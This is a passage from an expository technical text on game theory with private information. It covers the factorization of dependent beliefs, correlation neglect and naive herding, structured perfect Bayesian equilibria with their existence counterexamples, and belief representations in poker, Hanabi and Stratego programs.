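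Suppose player 1 always bets with the king, bets with probability 1/3 with the jack, and never bets with the queen. After a bet, player 1's weights are 1 for the king, 0 for the queen and 1/3 for the jack. For each card player 2 might hold, the observer adds player 1's weights for the other two cards. The sums are 4/3 for the queen, 1 for the jack and 1/3 for the king, which normalize to probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. Player 2 has not acted, but the belief about player 2's card still changes, because the bet makes it more likely that player 1 holds the king, and both players cannot hold it.

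Now suppose player 2 calls the bet. Player 2 always calls with the king, calls with the queen with probability 1/3, and never calls with the jack.

| Player 1's card, player 2's card | After the bet | Product of the separate probabilities | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/7 |
| king, jack | 3/8 | 9/32 | 0 |
| jack, king | 1/8 | 1/32 | 3/7 |
| jack, queen | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
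| king, king | 0 | 3/32 | 0 |
| jack, jack | 0 | 3/32 | 0 |

An observer who multiplied the separate probabilities after the bet would assign probability 3/16 to deals in which both players hold the same card. In the correct table, the call lowers the probability that player 1 holds the king from 3/4 to 3/7.

If two players each hold two cards from a 52-card deck, each player has 1,326 possible hands, and there are 1,624,350 possible deals. The observer needs only 2,652 weights, one for each possible hand of each player, and the rule that no card can be in both hands.

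Beliefs about the players' cards remain dependent even though each player has a separate weight. To find the probability of one player's card, the observer has to sum over everyone else's cards, which can take a long time with many players unless P_0 has a simple structure. If an observation such as the newspaper's report creates new dependence, its likelihood becomes a second fixed factor beside P_0. If the players draw new cards during the game, the factor does not stay fixed.

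### Treating some players as one

Dependence often involves only a few players. If the newspaper's report is about investors 1 and 2, the observer can treat them as a single player whose private variable is the pair (θ_1, θ_2). The theorem then applies to this block and the other investors, because its proof does not require a private variable to belong to one person. With ten investors and binary signals, the observer needs four entries for the block and one probability for each of the other eight investors, instead of a table of 1,024 entries. Each investor in the block still has to use their own signal as evidence about the other.

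An observation that connects two blocks merges them. If the newspaper also reports that exactly one of investors 2 and 3 has invested, the block grows to three people and eight combinations. Knowing signal 2 would not make signals 1 and 3 independent, because both reports depend on investor 2's decision, which signal 2 does not determine. Smaller tables are enough when the reports depend only on the signals. Suppose one analyst reports whether signals 1 and 2 agree, another reports whether signals 2 and 3 agree, and the analysts' errors are independent. Signals 1 and 3 are then independent given signal 2, so a table for investors 1 and 2 and another for investors 2 and 3 together contain all the information in the full table. A chain of ten investors linked this way needs nine tables of four entries each. If the reports link every investor to every other, the full table may be needed.

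### Moving the dependence into the payoffs

An analyst who is looking for equilibria, not beliefs, has another option. Player i chooses by averaging its payoff u_i over the others' private variables, with weights P(θ_−i | θ_i). Choose any distribution P* in which the private variables are independent, and replace the payoff by

new u_i(a, θ) = u_i(a, θ) × P(θ_−i | θ_i) / P*(θ_−i).

When player i averages the new payoff using P*, the factor P*(θ_−i) cancels, which leaves the original average. Every strategy therefore has the same expected payoff in both games, so the games have the same Bayesian equilibria even though the types in the new game are independent.

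In the card game, let P* give probability 1/3 to each card the opponent might hold. The new game multiplies the payoffs for possible deals by 3/2 and those for impossible deals by 0. Suppose each player antes one chip and a bet is one more chip. If player 2 holds the jack and faces a bet, she knows that player 1 has the king, so calling loses 2 and folding loses 1. In the new game, she believes that player 1 has the king with probability 3/4 and the jack with probability 1/4. Calling is worth 3/4 × 3/2 × (−2) = −2.25 and folding is worth −1.125. Both values are 9/8 of those in the original game, so folding is still better.

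The method requires that P* give positive probability to everything player i considers possible and that payoffs be allowed to depend on everyone's private variables, even if they did not originally. The beliefs in the new game are not forecasts; for example, they give probability 1/4 to a second jack. The two games may also have different perfect Bayesian equilibria, because optimal responses off the equilibrium path can differ. If player 1 bets only with the king, a player 2 who holds the king should never see a bet. In the new game, that player would infer from a bet that both players hold kings. Every payoff is then zero, so any response is optimal.

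### Measuring the dependence

An approximate method throws some of the dependence away, so it helps to measure how much there is. Total correlation does this:

T = Σ P(θ_1, ..., θ_n) × log₂ [P(θ_1, ..., θ_n) / (P(θ_1) × ... × P(θ_n))].

Total correlation is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise. It equals H(θ_1) + ... + H(θ_n) − H(θ_1, ..., θ_n), where H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. Two fair coins that always agree have a total correlation of 1 bit. The three-card deal has a total correlation of 0.585 bits, which falls to 0.406 bits after player 1 bets.

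When each public action depends only on its player's own variable and the public history, total correlation cannot rise on average. To see why, let I(X; A) be the average reduction in the entropy of X from learning A, which is never negative. When player i takes action A, the average fall in total correlation is

I(θ_1; A) + ... + I(θ_n; A) − I(θ_1, ..., θ_n; A).

The action depends on the private variables only through θ_i, so the last term equals I(θ_i; A) and cancels one of the others. This leaves the sum of I(θ_j; A) over all players j except i, which cannot be negative. Total correlation therefore falls, on average, by this sum, in which each term is the information the action gives about one other player's private variable. Simultaneous actions can be treated one at a time, as in the earlier proof.

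When the project's quality is unknown, the two investors' signals initially have a total correlation of 0.0956 bits. This falls to 0.0721 if investor 1 invests and 0.0424 if she stays out, for an average of 0.0602. The average drop of 0.0354 bits is the information her decision gives about investor 2's signal.

The result holds only on average, and a particular action can raise total correlation a lot. Suppose two private variables are both 0 with probability 0.98, both 1 with probability 0.01, and both 2 with probability 0.01. They are always equal, but there is so little uncertainty that their total correlation is only 0.16 bits. If player 1's action reveals only that θ_1 is not 0, the remaining two combinations are equally likely and total correlation rises to 1 bit. An observer who had ignored the dependence as negligible would then think that the variables might well differ. The action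 reveals this with probability 0.02, and otherwise total correlation falls to zero, so the average total correlation after the action is only 0.02 bits.

Total correlation T also limits the error from multiplying the separate probabilities. By a standard inequality, the product differs from the true probability of any event by at most the square root of 0.347 × T, which is 0.158 after investor 1 invests. The largest actual error is 0.135, not far below this limit. It occurs for the event that the two signals agree, which has probability 0.68, while the product gives 0.545.

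### Projecting back to a product

If the private variables change and keep influencing one another, new dependence arises in every round and the exact methods need much more computation. Boyen and Koller propose removing this dependence each round. The observer starts the round with a belief that is a product and updates it exactly, using the true rule for how the variables change and the latest observation. The result is usually not a product, so the observer replaces it with the product of its separate probabilities for each variable and starts the next round from that. Among all products Q, this one is closest to the updated belief P in relative entropy, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × log(P / Q), on which total correlation is also based.

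The danger is that small errors will accumulate over many rounds. Whether they do depends on how fast the process forgets its past. Boyen and Koller measure this with a mixing rate γ. For any two starting points, they compare the probabilities of what happens next and add up the overlap. The smallest overlap over all pairs of starting points is γ. They prove that one step of the process reduces the relative entropy between any two beliefs by at least a factor of 1 − γ. If each projection adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is at most

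ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + ... = ε / γ,

however long the process runs.

The two workshops from the earlier copying example show both outcomes. Workshop 2 copies workshop 1's method with probability 0.2 each round, and nobody observes anything. If the methods never change in any other way, workshop 2 will almost certainly end up with workshop 1's method, so the true probability that both are good approaches 0.5, but the projected belief restarts at 0.25 every round. If each workshop also replaces its method with probability 0.3 after each round, and the new method is equally likely to be good or bad, the true probability settles at 0.290, so the projected belief is never off by more than about 0.04.

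Private variables that never change have a mixing rate of zero, so the theorem gives no limit for them, and most of the games considered so far have fixed private variables. Suppose a report reveals that exactly one of two investors has a high signal, and each is equally likely to be the one. An observer who projects assigns each signal a probability of 1/2 of being high. If investor 1's signal is later revealed to be high, the observer still assigns 1/2 to investor 2's signal, although it is certainly low. If each signal had instead changed independently with probability 0.1 per round, and investor 1's current signal were revealed to be high after five rounds, the correct probability that investor 2's signal is high would be 0.446, and the projected 1/2 would do little harm.

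The guarantee can be weak even when every variable can change. For ten binary variables that each change independently with probability 0.1, the mixing rate of each one is 0.2, but the rate for all ten together is below 0.01. Boyen and Koller recover the rate of 0.2 by using the fact that the approximate belief is a product, even if the true belief is not. If each part of the process depends on at most r others and influences at most q, their rate is (γ / r)^q. With γ = 0.3 and r = q = 2, this is 0.0225, so the limit on the expected error is 44 times the error of a single projection. This limit is on the average over possible observations, so the error after a very unlikely one can be large, although it then shrinks.

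In practice the method can do much better than these limits suggest. Boyen and Koller found it orders of magnitude faster than exact updating, and only slightly less accurate, on models of a water purification plant and motorway traffic. Strongly related variables should stay in one block, which makes each projection more accurate but each update slower. None of this guarantees good play in a game, because even a small error in a belief can change which action a player chooses.

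### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also ignore dependence without meaning to. Suppose good and bad projects are equally likely, and investor 1 follows a signal that is right with probability 0.8. Investor 2 copies her. If both invest, the probability that the project is good is still 0.8, because the copy adds no information. Someone who treats the two decisions as independent evidence gets 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If three more investors copy her, the same mistake gives 0.999.

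This observer is wrong about investor 2's strategy, which violates condition 4 (everyone knows the strategies). Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study what happens when everyone makes this mistake. Players move one after another. Each receives a private signal about a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, sees all previous actions, and chooses an action that reveals exactly how likely it thinks state 1 is. A rational player combines its own signal with only the last action, which already reflects all the earlier signals. A naive player thinks each predecessor used only a private signal.

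The effect is easiest to see in log odds, the logarithm of P(1) / P(0), because independent pieces of evidence add up. Player 2 makes no mistake, because player 1 had nobody to learn from. Player 3 adds the log odds of players 1 and 2 to its own signal, so it counts player 1's signal twice. Player 4 counts the first signal four times, the second twice and the third once. In general, player t gives the signal of an earlier player τ a weight of 2^(t − 1 − τ) instead of the correct weight of 1.

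Suppose every signal is right with probability 0.8, and only the first two turn out to be wrong. A rational player 10 has seen two wrong signals and eight right ones, and gives the truth odds of 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. If the players are naive, the third gives the wrong state odds of 4² to 1, the fourth 4⁴ to 1, and the fifth 4⁸ to 1. The later, correct signals never outweigh the first two, because the weight naive players put on those early signals keeps doubling.

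In Eyster and Rabin's model, signals vary in strength and can be arbitrarily convincing, so rational players almost surely learn the truth. Naive players also become certain, but with positive probability they become certain of the wrong state. The table shows how often players in one of Eyster and Rabin's simulations gave the true state a probability of 0.05 or less.

| Player | Rational | Naive |
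|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.112 |

About 11% of naive groups end up certain and wrong. Rational players can't be confidently wrong that often. Eyster and Rabin show that in any model of this kind with equal priors, the probability that a rational player is at least 99% sure of the wrong state is at most 1/99. Naive players may even do worse than if they hadn't watched the others. If the loss is the fourth power of the distance between action and state, someone who always chooses 1/2 loses 1/16, while naive players lose about 1/9 on average in the long run. With squared distance, always choosing 1/2 would lose 1/4, so watching others would still help.

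Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap in the proof that naive players always become certain. The rescaled log odds approach a limit, and the proof requires that limit to be nonzero. Eyster and Rabin had shown only that the rescaled log odds are eventually nonzero, which does not rule out a limit of zero. The conclusion still holds because the limit is the sum of a term from the first signal, which has a continuous distribution, and an independent remainder, so it equals zero with probability zero.

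### Do people really neglect correlation?

Eyster and Rabin describe their players' naivety as an extreme simplification. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested a milder version in the laboratory, mostly with students at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's estimate and the average of A's and B's can work out B's. Participants had to pass a test on how the numbers they saw were produced.

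In one task the computers' numbers were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Enke and Zimmermann describe each answer by a number χ that is 0 if the participant fully corrects for the repetition and 1 if the participant averages the messages as they stand:

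answer = correct mean + (3/8) × χ × (A's number − the mean of the other three).

The median answer of 9.1 corresponds to a χ of 0.64. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups differed significantly in the predicted direction. On average, χ was 0.38 higher in the group with repeated information. This group also earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned on top of their fixed fee. Tripling the rewards made participants spend more time but did not improve their answers.

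Most participants had a χ close to either 0 or 1, which the averages don't show. They either saw the problem and solved it or missed it. The size of the effect also varied between groups. According to Enke and Zimmermann's figures, the median χ was 0.68 in the main group, but only 0.24 in a group that had unlimited time to read the instructions and 0.39 in a group with a slightly different design.

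Further treatments indicate that participants struggled to notice the repetition, not to do the arithmetic. The neglect disappeared with only two computers and one average, although this test was very easy because the average was itself the right answer. When participants saw three different messages based on the same two computers, χ rose by 0.34, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When they alternated between repeated and independent information, which drew attention to the difference, χ fell by 0.25. This suggests that a warning about a shared source may help more than lessons in probability.

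### Why people may miss it

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, explain correlation neglect using graphs like the ones for the investors. Exact updating can proceed one variable at a time, by passing information along the graph's arrows in either direction. Each step uses both the facts a person has observed and the unobserved variables already considered. Ellis and Spiegler's decision-maker follows the same procedure but passes information along only some of the paths. In the case most relevant here, the person draws inferences only from observed facts. Each unobserved variable then depends only on those facts, so the person treats all unobserved variables as independent given the facts and neglects any remaining correlation between them.

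For example, investor 3, who has a high signal and has seen investor 1 invest, should believe with probability 0.661 that the other two signals are both high. If he draws no inferences from unobserved variables, he multiplies his separate probabilities, 0.864 for investor 1's signal and 0.729 for investor 2's, and gets 0.630. He would then turn down a worthwhile contract that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if both signals are high. If he also can't follow paths longer than two arrows, his belief about investor 2's signal is wrong too. Investor 1's action is three arrows away from that signal, so investor 3 ignores the action, puts the probability that investor 2's signal is high at 0.68, and gets 0.588 for both signals being high.

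The model also fits a pattern that Ellis and Spiegler find across experiments on auctions, voting, markets and public goods. People come closer to the rational choice when they see what others have done than when they have to imagine it. They can draw inferences from an action only when they have observed it.

Double counting can also arise in the model. In one of Ellis and Spiegler's games, players move in turn and each tries to guess the sum of all signals so far. Player t sees its own signal, its predecessor's signal and its predecessor's action. If the earlier players were rational, that action equals the sum of the first t signals, so player t only needs to add its own. Ellis and Spiegler's player cannot reason through a collider such as this action, and so does not realise that the predecessor's signal already explains part of it. It estimates the sum of the older signals as (t − 1)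 / t times the action, then adds the predecessor's signal again. Player 2 therefore gives its predecessor's signal a weight of 1.5 and the oldest signal a weight of 0.5. (A formula in the paper gives the oldest signal a weight of 1, which does not follow from the derivation.) Ellis and Spiegler's players thus give too much weight to the signal just before their own, whereas the players in Eyster and Rabin's model of naive learning give too much to the earliest signals.

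## What does the separation save when a game is solved?

A joint belief needs a probability for every combination of the state and the private variables. With N players, K possible values for each private variable and M states, there are M × K^N combinations. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the belief takes M × K^N − 1 numbers. A separated belief takes M − 1 numbers for the state and K − 1 for each player in each state, which comes to

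(M − 1) + M × N × (K − 1).

With ten players, ten possible values per player and two states, the joint belief requires about 20 billion numbers and the separated belief requires 181. At eight bytes per number, the joint belief takes up about 160 gigabytes and the separated belief less than two kilobytes. Adding an eleventh player would make the joint belief ten times as large but add only 18 numbers to the separated belief.

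Solving a game means finding equilibrium strategies, and a strategy has to specify an action after every history. If two players each have two actions, there are 1,048,576 possible public histories after ten rounds. Separate beliefs help more if players can choose their actions based on those beliefs alone.

### Acting on beliefs instead of histories

Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos built an algorithm on this idea for their games without a common state, where one belief per player is enough. They call an equilibrium structured if each player's action depends only on that player's current private variable and the list of per-player beliefs, b = (b_1, ..., b_n). The list never gets longer, and Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016) use this property to treat games that never end in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*.

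A player can forget their own earlier types without losing anything, because those types are not evidence about the other players and do not affect future rewards. But forgetting the public history is a real restriction, as some of the examples below show.

### The backward pass and the forward pass

Let γ_i(a_i | θ_i) be player i's rule for a single round, which gives the probability of each action for each private variable. Let V_i^t(b, θ_i) be the total reward that player i expects from round t to the end if the public beliefs are b and its private variable is θ_i. The backward pass starts from the last round, T:

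1. Set V_i^(T+1) to zero for every player, because no rewards follow the last round.
2. For round t and every possible list b, find rules γ* = (γ*_1, ..., γ*_n) such that, for every player i and every θ_i, the choice γ*_i(· | θ_i) maximises the expected value of R_i(θ, a) + V_i^(t+1)(F(b, γ*, a), θ_i').
3. Store γ* as the solution for b, store the expected value it gives player i as V_i^t(b, θ_i), and go back one round.

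R_i is the round's reward, θ_i' is player i's next private variable, and F is the belief filter, which turns b into the next round's beliefs. The backward pass has to cover every b because the beliefs that will arise are not yet known.

The forward pass starts from the true initial beliefs. It looks up the stored rules, uses F to find the beliefs that follow each combination of actions, and repeats this for the next round. Vasal and colleagues prove that the resulting strategies and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses their full history. They also prove the converse, that the algorithm can produce every structured equilibrium.

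In step 2, γ* appears both as the solution and inside F, so the step is not an ordinary maximisation. A player who considers deviating can change its own action but not how the others interpret it, because they see only the action and interpret it using the rule they expect the player to follow. F must therefore contain the equilibrium rule even for that player. With F fixed, the player faces an ordinary decision problem in which only b and its own private variable matter.

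The condition also has to hold for values of θ_i that b_i rules out. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) explains why: a player who has deviated may have a type that the others consider impossible and still has to choose an action.

### Paying for a public good

Vasal and colleagues illustrate the method with the public-goods game mentioned earlier, whose two-round version is small enough to check by hand. In each round, the two players decide at the same time whether to pay, and both receive 1 if at least one does. Paying costs a low-cost player 0.2 and a high-cost player 1.2. Each player's cost is private, stays fixed, and is independently high with probability 0.1.

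In round 2, a high-cost player never pays. A low-cost player earns 0.8 by paying, so it pays if the probability that the other will pay is below 0.8. Let b_i be the probability that player i's cost is high. Some beliefs allow several solutions, and the example uses the following one.

| Beliefs before round 2 | Low-cost player 1 pays with probability | Low-cost player 2 pays with probability |
|---|---|---|
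| b_1 and b_2 both below 0.2 | 0.8 / (1 − b_1) | 0.8 / (1 − b_2) |
| b_1 below 0.2, b_2 above | 1 | 0 |
| b_1 above 0.2, b_2 below | 0 | 1 |
| both above 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle two rows, the player with the reputation for high costs leaves the other to pay.

In one equilibrium, player 1 never pays in round 1, and player 2 pays exactly when its cost is low. If a low-cost player 2 pays, it earns 0.8 now and reveals its cost. The probability of a high cost is then 0.1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. Both players randomise in round 2, and player 2 can expect another 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If it refuses, nobody pays in round 1, and player 1 concludes that player 2's cost is high. Player 1 then pays in round 2 if its own cost is low, so player 2 expects only 0.9 in total, which is less than it expects from paying.

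This calculation must use the equilibrium rule in F, because player 1 cannot see that player 2 has changed its plan. If the algorithm instead used the rule player 2 is considering, "refuse even with a low cost", refusing would carry no information, b_2 would stay at 0.1, and the algorithm would wrongly value round 2 at 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Player 1 prefers to refuse in round 1 even if its cost is low, because it expects 1.7 from refusing and 1.6 from paying. A payment would be a surprise, and the algorithm's rule for surprises leaves b_1 at 0.1. If player 2 instead took the payment as proof of a high cost, paying would be worth 1.78 and the equilibrium would no longer hold. That inference would be odd, because a high-cost player loses by paying, but Bayes' rule alone does not rule it out.

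The players' roles can also be reversed, and there is a symmetric equilibrium too. In that one, each low-cost player pays in round 1 with probability 0.741. With no second round, the corresponding probability would be 0.889. The difference is due to reputation: a refusal raises the probability of a high cost from 0.1 to 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.2. (The paper's formula for this belief gives 0.13, which does not agree with Bayes' rule.)

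### Games without a last round

The backward pass starts from the last round, so it cannot solve a game that never ends. For such games, with future rewards discounted by a factor δ per round, Vasal and colleagues replace it with one equation in which the same functions V_i appear on both sides. The solver must find the V_i and the rules together. In ordinary decision problems, one can solve such equations by starting from any guess and improving it repeatedly, but the usual proof that this works does not apply here because the equation is not a maximisation.

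The public-goods game was solved on a grid of beliefs for δ = 0, 0.5 and 0.95. As δ rises, low-cost players refuse to pay for a wider range of beliefs, as reputation would suggest. More surprisingly, high-cost players sometimes pay when the public believes that their own cost is probably low and the other player's is probably high. A high-cost player loses 0.2 by paying, but this helps the two players coordinate, and a player gains 1 whenever the other pays instead. In simulations with δ = 0.95, the players learned each other's costs within a few rounds from almost any initial beliefs.

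The equilibrium also comes close to full coordination. The table shows rewards per round for δ = 0.95.

| Player's cost | Best without coordination | Equilibrium | Best with full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.300 to 0.395 | 0.4 |

The comparison is rough because the benchmarks assume that both players have the same cost, while the equilibrium figures cover every pair of beliefs about the two costs.

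### The common-information approach

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis reached a similar algorithm in 2015 from the theory of teams, whose members share a goal but not their information. Their approach splits each player's knowledge into a common part and a private part. One can then imagine a player using only the common part to choose a rule that covers every possible value of its private variable, then applying the rule to the actual value. Everyone can follow the first step, so everyone can compute the same beliefs.

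Ouyang and colleagues define a one-round game for each round and each possible public belief. Its payoffs include the value of later rounds, which depends on how observers will update their beliefs. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium together with an update rule consistent with it. This is the same circular problem as in step 2, and they note that solving it once is as hard as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-round game.

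Their method handles surprises differently, by having players keep a second belief alongside the usual one. Players form this second belief as if past actions had been fixed in advance, without using what strategies reveal. After a surprise, they can believe anything that is possible under the second belief. They cannot, for example, believe that a transmitter still has a message that everyone knows has left.

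The example is a game between two transmitters that share a channel, with the same rules for collisions and storage as in Mahajan's cooperative version. A new message arrives at each transmitter with probability 0.5 per round, and a transmitter loses 2 if a message arrives while its store is full. Both earn 1 when a message gets through. In the last round, a transmitter with a message should send it if the other sends with probability below 2/3. If each has a message with probability below 2/3, both send whatever they have. If only transmitter 2's probability is above 2/3, transmitter 2 sends and transmitter 1 waits.

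Suppose transmitter 2 has a message and the public probability that transmitter 1 has one is 0.5. When the public probability that transmitter 2 has a message rises past 2/3, transmitter 2's expected reward jumps from 0 to 1, because transmitter 1 stops transmitting. Such jumps make it difficult to prove that the equations have a solution.

### Does a structured equilibrium always exist?

Standard proofs that an equilibrium exists require payoffs to vary continuously with strategies. Here payoffs may jump because the value of later rounds can jump, as it does for the transmitters, and because the belief filter can jump when an action's probability reaches zero.

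For two players with two types and two actions each, Vasal and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an equilibrium to exist. It concerns the advantage of one action over the other for a given type, as a function of everyone's rules. Wherever this advantage jumps, it must be zero or keep the same sign nearby. The condition is not necessary, since round 1 of the public-goods game fails it and still has three equilibria. When the condition fails, one can search for equilibria by cases. Each of the four types chooses the first action with probability 0, 1 or something in between, which gives 3^4 = 81 cases, many of them quick to check. For ten players with ten types each, there would be 3^100 cases, or about 5 × 10^47.

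Ouyang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium based on beliefs exists in games where players cannot affect how the private variables change and no player's reward depends on its own private variable. Players can then ignore what they privately know, so their actions reveal nothing. The researchers conjectured that such an equilibrium also exists in their general model.

The conjecture is false. *Dynamic Games among Teams* gives a counterexample with three rounds, and Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) give a simpler one with two rounds in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*. Alice privately sees a number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. She then keeps the number or flips its sign, and earns a small bonus, say 0.1, for keeping it. Bob sees whether she kept or flipped it, but not the number itself, and chooses U or D. On top of any bonus, Alice receives 2 if the final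 number is +1 and Bob chose U, 1 if it is −1 and he chose D, and nothing otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Bob is indifferent between U and D when the final number is +1 with probability 1/3. Alice can produce this belief after either action by keeping a +1 with probability 1/3 and a −1 with probability 2/3. For her to randomise, she must be indifferent whichever number she sees. If Bob chooses U with probability u after she keeps the number and v after she flips it, this requires

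0.1 + 2u = 1 − v,

0.1 + (1 − u) = 2v.

The solution is u = 0.233 and v = 0.433. Bob must therefore respond differently to the two actions even though they leave him with the same belief, and a structured strategy does not allow that. If he responded to both with probability 1/3, Alice would always keep her number for the bonus. The final number would then be +1 with probability 1/2, and Bob would want to choose D.

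This equilibrium is the only one. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Alice's strategy above uses both actions with each number, so every equilibrium strategy for Bob has to leave her indifferent, which determines u and v. Bob then randomises, so every equilibrium strategy for Alice has to leave him willing to do so, which determines hers.

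Bob always has a best response that depends only on his belief. But he has many best responses, and he has to pick the one that keeps Alice indifferent. To do that, he needs to know whether Alice has already collected the bonus, even though this is irrelevant to his own payoff.

Letting players remember a fixed number of recent actions as well as the beliefs would not help. For any such number, *Dynamic Games among Teams* adds enough idle rounds between Alice's action and Bob's that Alice's action is no longer among those remembered when Bob acts.

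The counterexample also contradicts the claim in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* that structured equilibria always exist in games with finitely many rounds. The proof takes a limit of structured strategies and assumes that the limit is structured too. But two histories can produce slightly different beliefs that players respond to differently. If the beliefs converge while the responses stay different, the limit prescribes different responses to the same belief, so it is not structured.

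Failures of existence may matter less for approximate solutions. Suppose Alice keeps a +1 with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3. Bob's beliefs after the two actions become 0.338 and 0.336, so a structured strategy can use u = 0.233 for one and v = 0.433 for the other. Alice is still indifferent, and Bob gets only about 0.003 less than he would from his best response. A solver that tolerates small errors could accept this, although its strategy would have to change sharply between two almost identical beliefs.

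Some narrower classes of games have exact existence results. *Dynamic Games among Teams* proves that structured equilibria exist when revealing private information makes no difference to the player who reveals it. This is the case, for example, when nobody who can use the information affects that player's rewards. Alice and Bob's game is outside this class because Bob's best choice depends on Alice's number and her reward depends on his choice.

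Players can also keep the whole public history and summarise only their private information. An equilibrium then always exists in the finite games that *Dynamic Games among Teams* studies. Tang and colleagues look more generally for summaries that players can compute without knowing the strategies. One of their conditions guarantees an equilibrium, and a stronger one also preserves the payoffs of every Nash equilibrium and every sequential equilibrium. A public belief does not qualify, because players need to know the strategies to compute it. It is an open question whether any summary that depends on strategies can offer similar guarantees.

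### Equilibria the method misses and the cost that remains

Even when structured equilibria exist, other equilibria may be better for the players. Suppose two players have no private information. In round 1 they each call heads or tails, with no effect on rewards. In round 2 each chooses L or R. They receive 2 and 1 if both choose L, 1 and 2 if both choose R, and nothing if their choices differ. They can agree to choose L if their calls matched and R otherwise. If both call at random, neither can change the odds of a match, and each expects 1.5.

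A structured strategy cannot carry out this agreement, because with no private variables the beliefs never change. The players have to choose independently of the calls, so they cannot both expect 1.5. This example contradicts a lemma by Vasal and colleagues that structured strategies can achieve any combination of expected rewards that general strategies can. Structured strategies cannot carry out agreements to punish past behaviour for the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues mention the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where such threats can sustain cooperation that would not hold in a single round.

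The method also still takes a lot of computation. Separation makes each belief short to write down, but the backward pass has to find a solution for every belief, and there is a continuum of them. A solver can restrict each probability to multiples of 0.1, which leaves 11 possible values. The table shows the result for players with two types each and no common state.

| Players | Numbers in a joint belief | Numbers in a separated belief | Separated beliefs on the grid |
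|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1,331 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 161,051 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | about 26 billion |

The solver has to find a fixed point for every entry in the last column, and in a game with finitely many rounds it must repeat this every round. For the opening example with ten players, ten values and two states, the grid would have more than 10^100 points. Values can also jump between neighbouring beliefs, which makes interpolation risky. Special structure can remove the need for a grid. In the Gaussian game with a hidden state, for example, linear strategies reduce the problem to a few coefficients per round.

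### Poker, Hanabi and Stratego

A program can also avoid the grid by working directly on the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) do this for two-player games in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. They adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays a game against itself many times, records how much better each action would have done at each decision point, and shifts probability towards the better actions. Their version also maintains beliefs at every decision point, including those that play never reaches.

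The probability of reaching a point in the tree is

(probability of the chance events) × (probability of player 1's actions) × (probability of player 2's actions).

This is again the fixed factor for dependent cards with one weight per player, and it is exact. Konicki and colleagues prove that their method finds a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss. For other games, they rely on experiments with two families of medium to large games, in which the method performed well in solution quality and running time. The failure in Alice and Bob's game does not arise because the strategies can use the whole history, but the game tree has to be small enough to search.

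In two-player Texas hold'em, a program keeps one weight for each of the 1,326 hands a player may hold. To evaluate a hand, it needs the total weight of the opposing hands that share no card with it. Adding them up separately for every hand would take more than 1.6 million steps. Instead, the program can compute the total weight W of all the opponent's hands and, for each card c, the weight W(c) of those that contain it. For a hand with cards c and d, the compatible weight is

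W − W(c) − W(d) + w(c, d),

where w(c, d) is the weight of that same hand, which the two subtractions have removed twice. If all the weights are 1, this gives 1,326 − 51 − 51 + 1 = 1,225, the number of two-card hands in the remaining 50 cards. The correction for shared cards is exact and takes only a few operations per hand.

Two older programs, DeepStack and ReBeL, made this representation well known. DeepStack beat professional players over about 44,000 hands in late 2016, and ReBeL followed in 2020. Both gave a neural network the probabilities of each player's possible hands and had it estimate what those hands were worth. These estimates were approximate, as was DeepStack's grouping of similar hands, but the separation added no approximation. Condition 4 fails in real play because a program does not know a human opponent's strategy. Between decisions, DeepStack therefore kept a record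 of what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand, instead of relying on an inferred belief about the opponent's cards.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, each player's private variable is the partner's hand. Both hands come from the same deck, so they are dependent throughout the game. There are 25 kinds of card and five cards in a hand, which allows up to 9.8 million sequences. The Bayesian Action Decoder, a program from 2019, kept a separate probability distribution for each card position, so it needed only 125 probabilities per hand instead of one for each sequence. This separation is only approximate. For example, if two positions each have probability 0.5 of holding the last red five, multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that both hold it, which is impossible. The program repeatedly adjusted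 its probabilities to account for the limited number of copies of each card. It averaged about 24.2 points out of 25 in two-player games, but that score measures its play as a whole, not the accuracy of its beliefs.

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces, then take turns moving them. The separation between players is exact because they choose their arrangements independently, see every move, and see both pieces after each attack. Each attack reveals a separate fact about each arrangement. If a referee announced only which piece had won, the arrangements would become dependent, as bidders' values do after an auction.

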